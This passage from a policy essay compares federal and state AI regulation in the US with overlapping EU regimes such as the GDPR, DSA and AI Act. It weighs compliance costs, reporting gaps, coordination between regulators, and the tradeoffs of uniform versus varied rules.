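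Members of Congress have proposed several federal replacements. A bipartisan House draft in June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July, two House Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would set uniform standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override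 state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

The wording of the June draft raises the question of where a model ends and a service begins, which drafters of a future law will also have to settle. A bar on state laws about developing models might not cover a rule about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, because that rule is about the service. But a company could argue that it can comply only by retraining the model. Lawyers would then dispute which state laws regulate models and which regulate services, to determine which survive.

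In a much-quoted 2022 estimate, Daniel Castro and colleagues at ITIF calculated that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Like Mueller's total, this is a projection by a group promoting a policy, in this case a federal privacy law. It assumes that all 50 states pass their own statutes. About 20 had comprehensive privacy laws by 2026, and many of those followed a common template, so a company that had complied with one could reuse much of its work for the next. The estimate also concerns personal data, so it doesn't apply directly to the cost of testing AI models.

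State AI laws show some of the same copying. In June, a bill awaiting the Illinois governor's decision borrowed from California's and New York's requirements that developers of the most advanced models plan against catastrophes. The bill added an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies. A developer that already had a plan for California would mostly need to hire the auditor, so complying with the third law should cost it much less than complying with the first. The number of state laws or bills is a poor measure of the burden unless someone also studies how similar they are.

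### Gaps and uncertainty

Efforts to spare companies duplicated work can create gaps. The AI Act's incident-reporting duties leave out developers of models below the systemic-risk threshold. Meyers and colleagues suggest that legislators may have done this to limit the burden and leave the duty with whoever had better information. If a homework app built on such a model gives a child dangerous instructions, the app's maker can fix its own filter without telling the developer, and other apps built on the same model may repeat the failure.

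Gaps in the rules do real harm in individual cases, but the total is harder to estimate than the cost of compliance. Researchers can count fake pictures on a social network, for instance, but not the ones that people made with a private tool and never posted. They would also have to know how many of the pictures a regulator could have prevented. A cost study that includes only companies' expenses leaves out this harm, so it will make almost any exemption look like a gain.

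Uncertainty about which law applies can benefit a company as well as burden it. ChatGPT's search function passed the DSA's user threshold almost a year before the Commission designated it, and in the meantime OpenAI did not have to carry out the risk assessments that follow designation. Lorente and Gardhouse quote a 2025 Commission document that describes the categories of platform and search engine as "becoming more and more intertwined". When a service falls between the two, the delay postpones expensive duties for the company and leaves users waiting longer for protection.

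A smaller company may have to gamble on whether a law covers its app. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it thinks there is an even chance the law applies, that compliance would cost €200,000, and that it would lose €300,000 if a regulator caught it unprepared. Ignoring the law has an expected cost of €150,000, so a company that can bear the risk will skip compliance, while a more cautious one will pay for compliance it may not need. A short official answer about the law's scope would help both, and would cost the regulator much less than €200,000.

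The Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) argues that markets without clear rules and predictable enforcement favor established companies, which can absorb the cost of uncertainty. This is plausible, since a large company has staff lawyers and can survive misreading the law, but the paper does not measure the effect. To test the claim, researchers would need to separate companies that left a market because they could not interpret the law from those that understood it but found compliance too expensive.

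### Several regulators and one product

Regulators with different aims can act on the same facts. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from different sources without proper consent, relying partly on data protection law that other authorities enforce. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a competition authority may examine whether a company complies with the GDPR, but must consult the data protection regulators and may not contradict their decisions. The ruling lowers the risk of conflicting orders but adds a round of correspondence between authorities.

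Regulators can also conflict when they apply the same law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, while its counterparts elsewhere in the EU let ChatGPT continue under the same GDPR. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. The service returned with an age check and a form that let people throughout the EU, not only in Italy, object to the use of their data for training.

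Joint guidance is the mildest remedy. In October 2025 the Commission and the EU's data protection board published draft guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act, so that companies wouldn't have to reconcile the two laws themselves. In the UK, Ofcom and the competition, data protection and financial regulators meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In a year-long pilot that began in 2024, a company with a new product could ask all four regulators a question and receive a single informal reply. Joint guidance addresses uncertainty directly, but informal advice doesn't bind a court, and guidance can't create a duty that every statute omits.

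A shared reporting system would do more to reduce duplicated work. In the United States, a 2023 government review found 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. That number doesn't measure cost, but it supports using one form that goes to every office entitled to it. Meyers and colleagues would ask companies to develop a similar system for AI incidents across industries, with a standard format and safeguards for trade secrets, security and competition law. Such a system could reduce duplication and also narrow a gap, provided the common form isn't limited to the information every regulator wants.

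A lead regulator goes further by giving one office the final say. The AI omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor under the AI Act for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems embedded in the largest platforms. The Commission expects this to align its priorities under the AI Act with those under the DSA. ChatGPT qualifies because OpenAI makes the model and the Commission has designated the service under the DSA. National authorities would generally still supervise a hospital chatbot that runs on another company's model.

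The GDPR shows the risk of relying on a lead regulator. Cross-border cases are led by the regulator in the country where a company has its EU headquarters, which for many large technology companies is Ireland. In a 2021 case, the Irish regulator first proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for not telling people enough about how it used their data. Other countries' regulators objected, the European board of regulators ordered a reassessment, and the final fine was €225 million. Without the right to object, Ireland's original decision would have applied across the EU. But the objections took time, and the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases in 2025 because they were slow.

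### What uniform rules cost

A uniform rule reduces duplicated work, but a mistake in it applies everywhere. The EU's rules on cookies, the small files that websites store on people's devices, are an example. A 2009 amendment required consent for most cookies, and people across the EU have clicked through banners ever since. The Commission now proposes letting people refuse with one click and making sites wait six months before asking again. If the change passes, it will come about seventeen years after the amendment, because no country could try a different rule by itself.

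Local variation also lets researchers find out whether a law works. California's legislature passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2002, and other states followed at different times over the next sixteen years. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft before and after states adopted such laws and estimated in 2011 that the laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. They could not have made that comparison if Congress had imposed the rule on every state at once. Companies still had to learn dozens of versions of one duty, and the study does not show that the knowledge gained was worth that burden.

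State legislators also learn from each other's failures. According to ABC News, governors vetoed or derailed broad AI bills as too burdensome, and legislators have largely moved to narrower ones on chatbots, employment and catastrophic risks. Colorado passed a broad law and then repealed it. A federal statute with the same defects would have burdened companies in all 50 states, and Congress rarely fixes its mistakes that quickly.

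Uniform rules may also be set at the weakest level legislators can agree on. In 2003 California banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had consented. Before the ban took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which gave advertisers one national rule that lets them send such email until the recipient asks them to stop. The act overrode most of California's law, so Californians lost its stricter protection.

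Uniformity also doesn't remove the cost of the rule itself, the F in the formula. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured websites' use of outside technology suppliers around the date in 2018 when the GDPR began to apply. A week after that date, the sites were using about 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. The GDPR is a single regulation that applies across the EU, so small companies can lose business under a harmonized law too.

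Congress could set a minimum and let states add to it, as it has done for the privacy of medical records, rather than preempt state law the way CAN-SPAM did. Companies would still have to follow the additions, but they could reuse their work on the federal part, and a weak national rule would not stop a state from protecting its residents. For duties that are expensive to repeat and hardly differ between places, such as the format of an incident report, Congress could forbid any variation.

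An expiry date is another safeguard. The three-year bar in the June draft would have let states legislate again if Congress had chosen badly. But three years is a long time in this field. A three-year bar that began in December 2023 would have ended only this month, after covering the whole period in which states wrote their first laws for the most advanced models.
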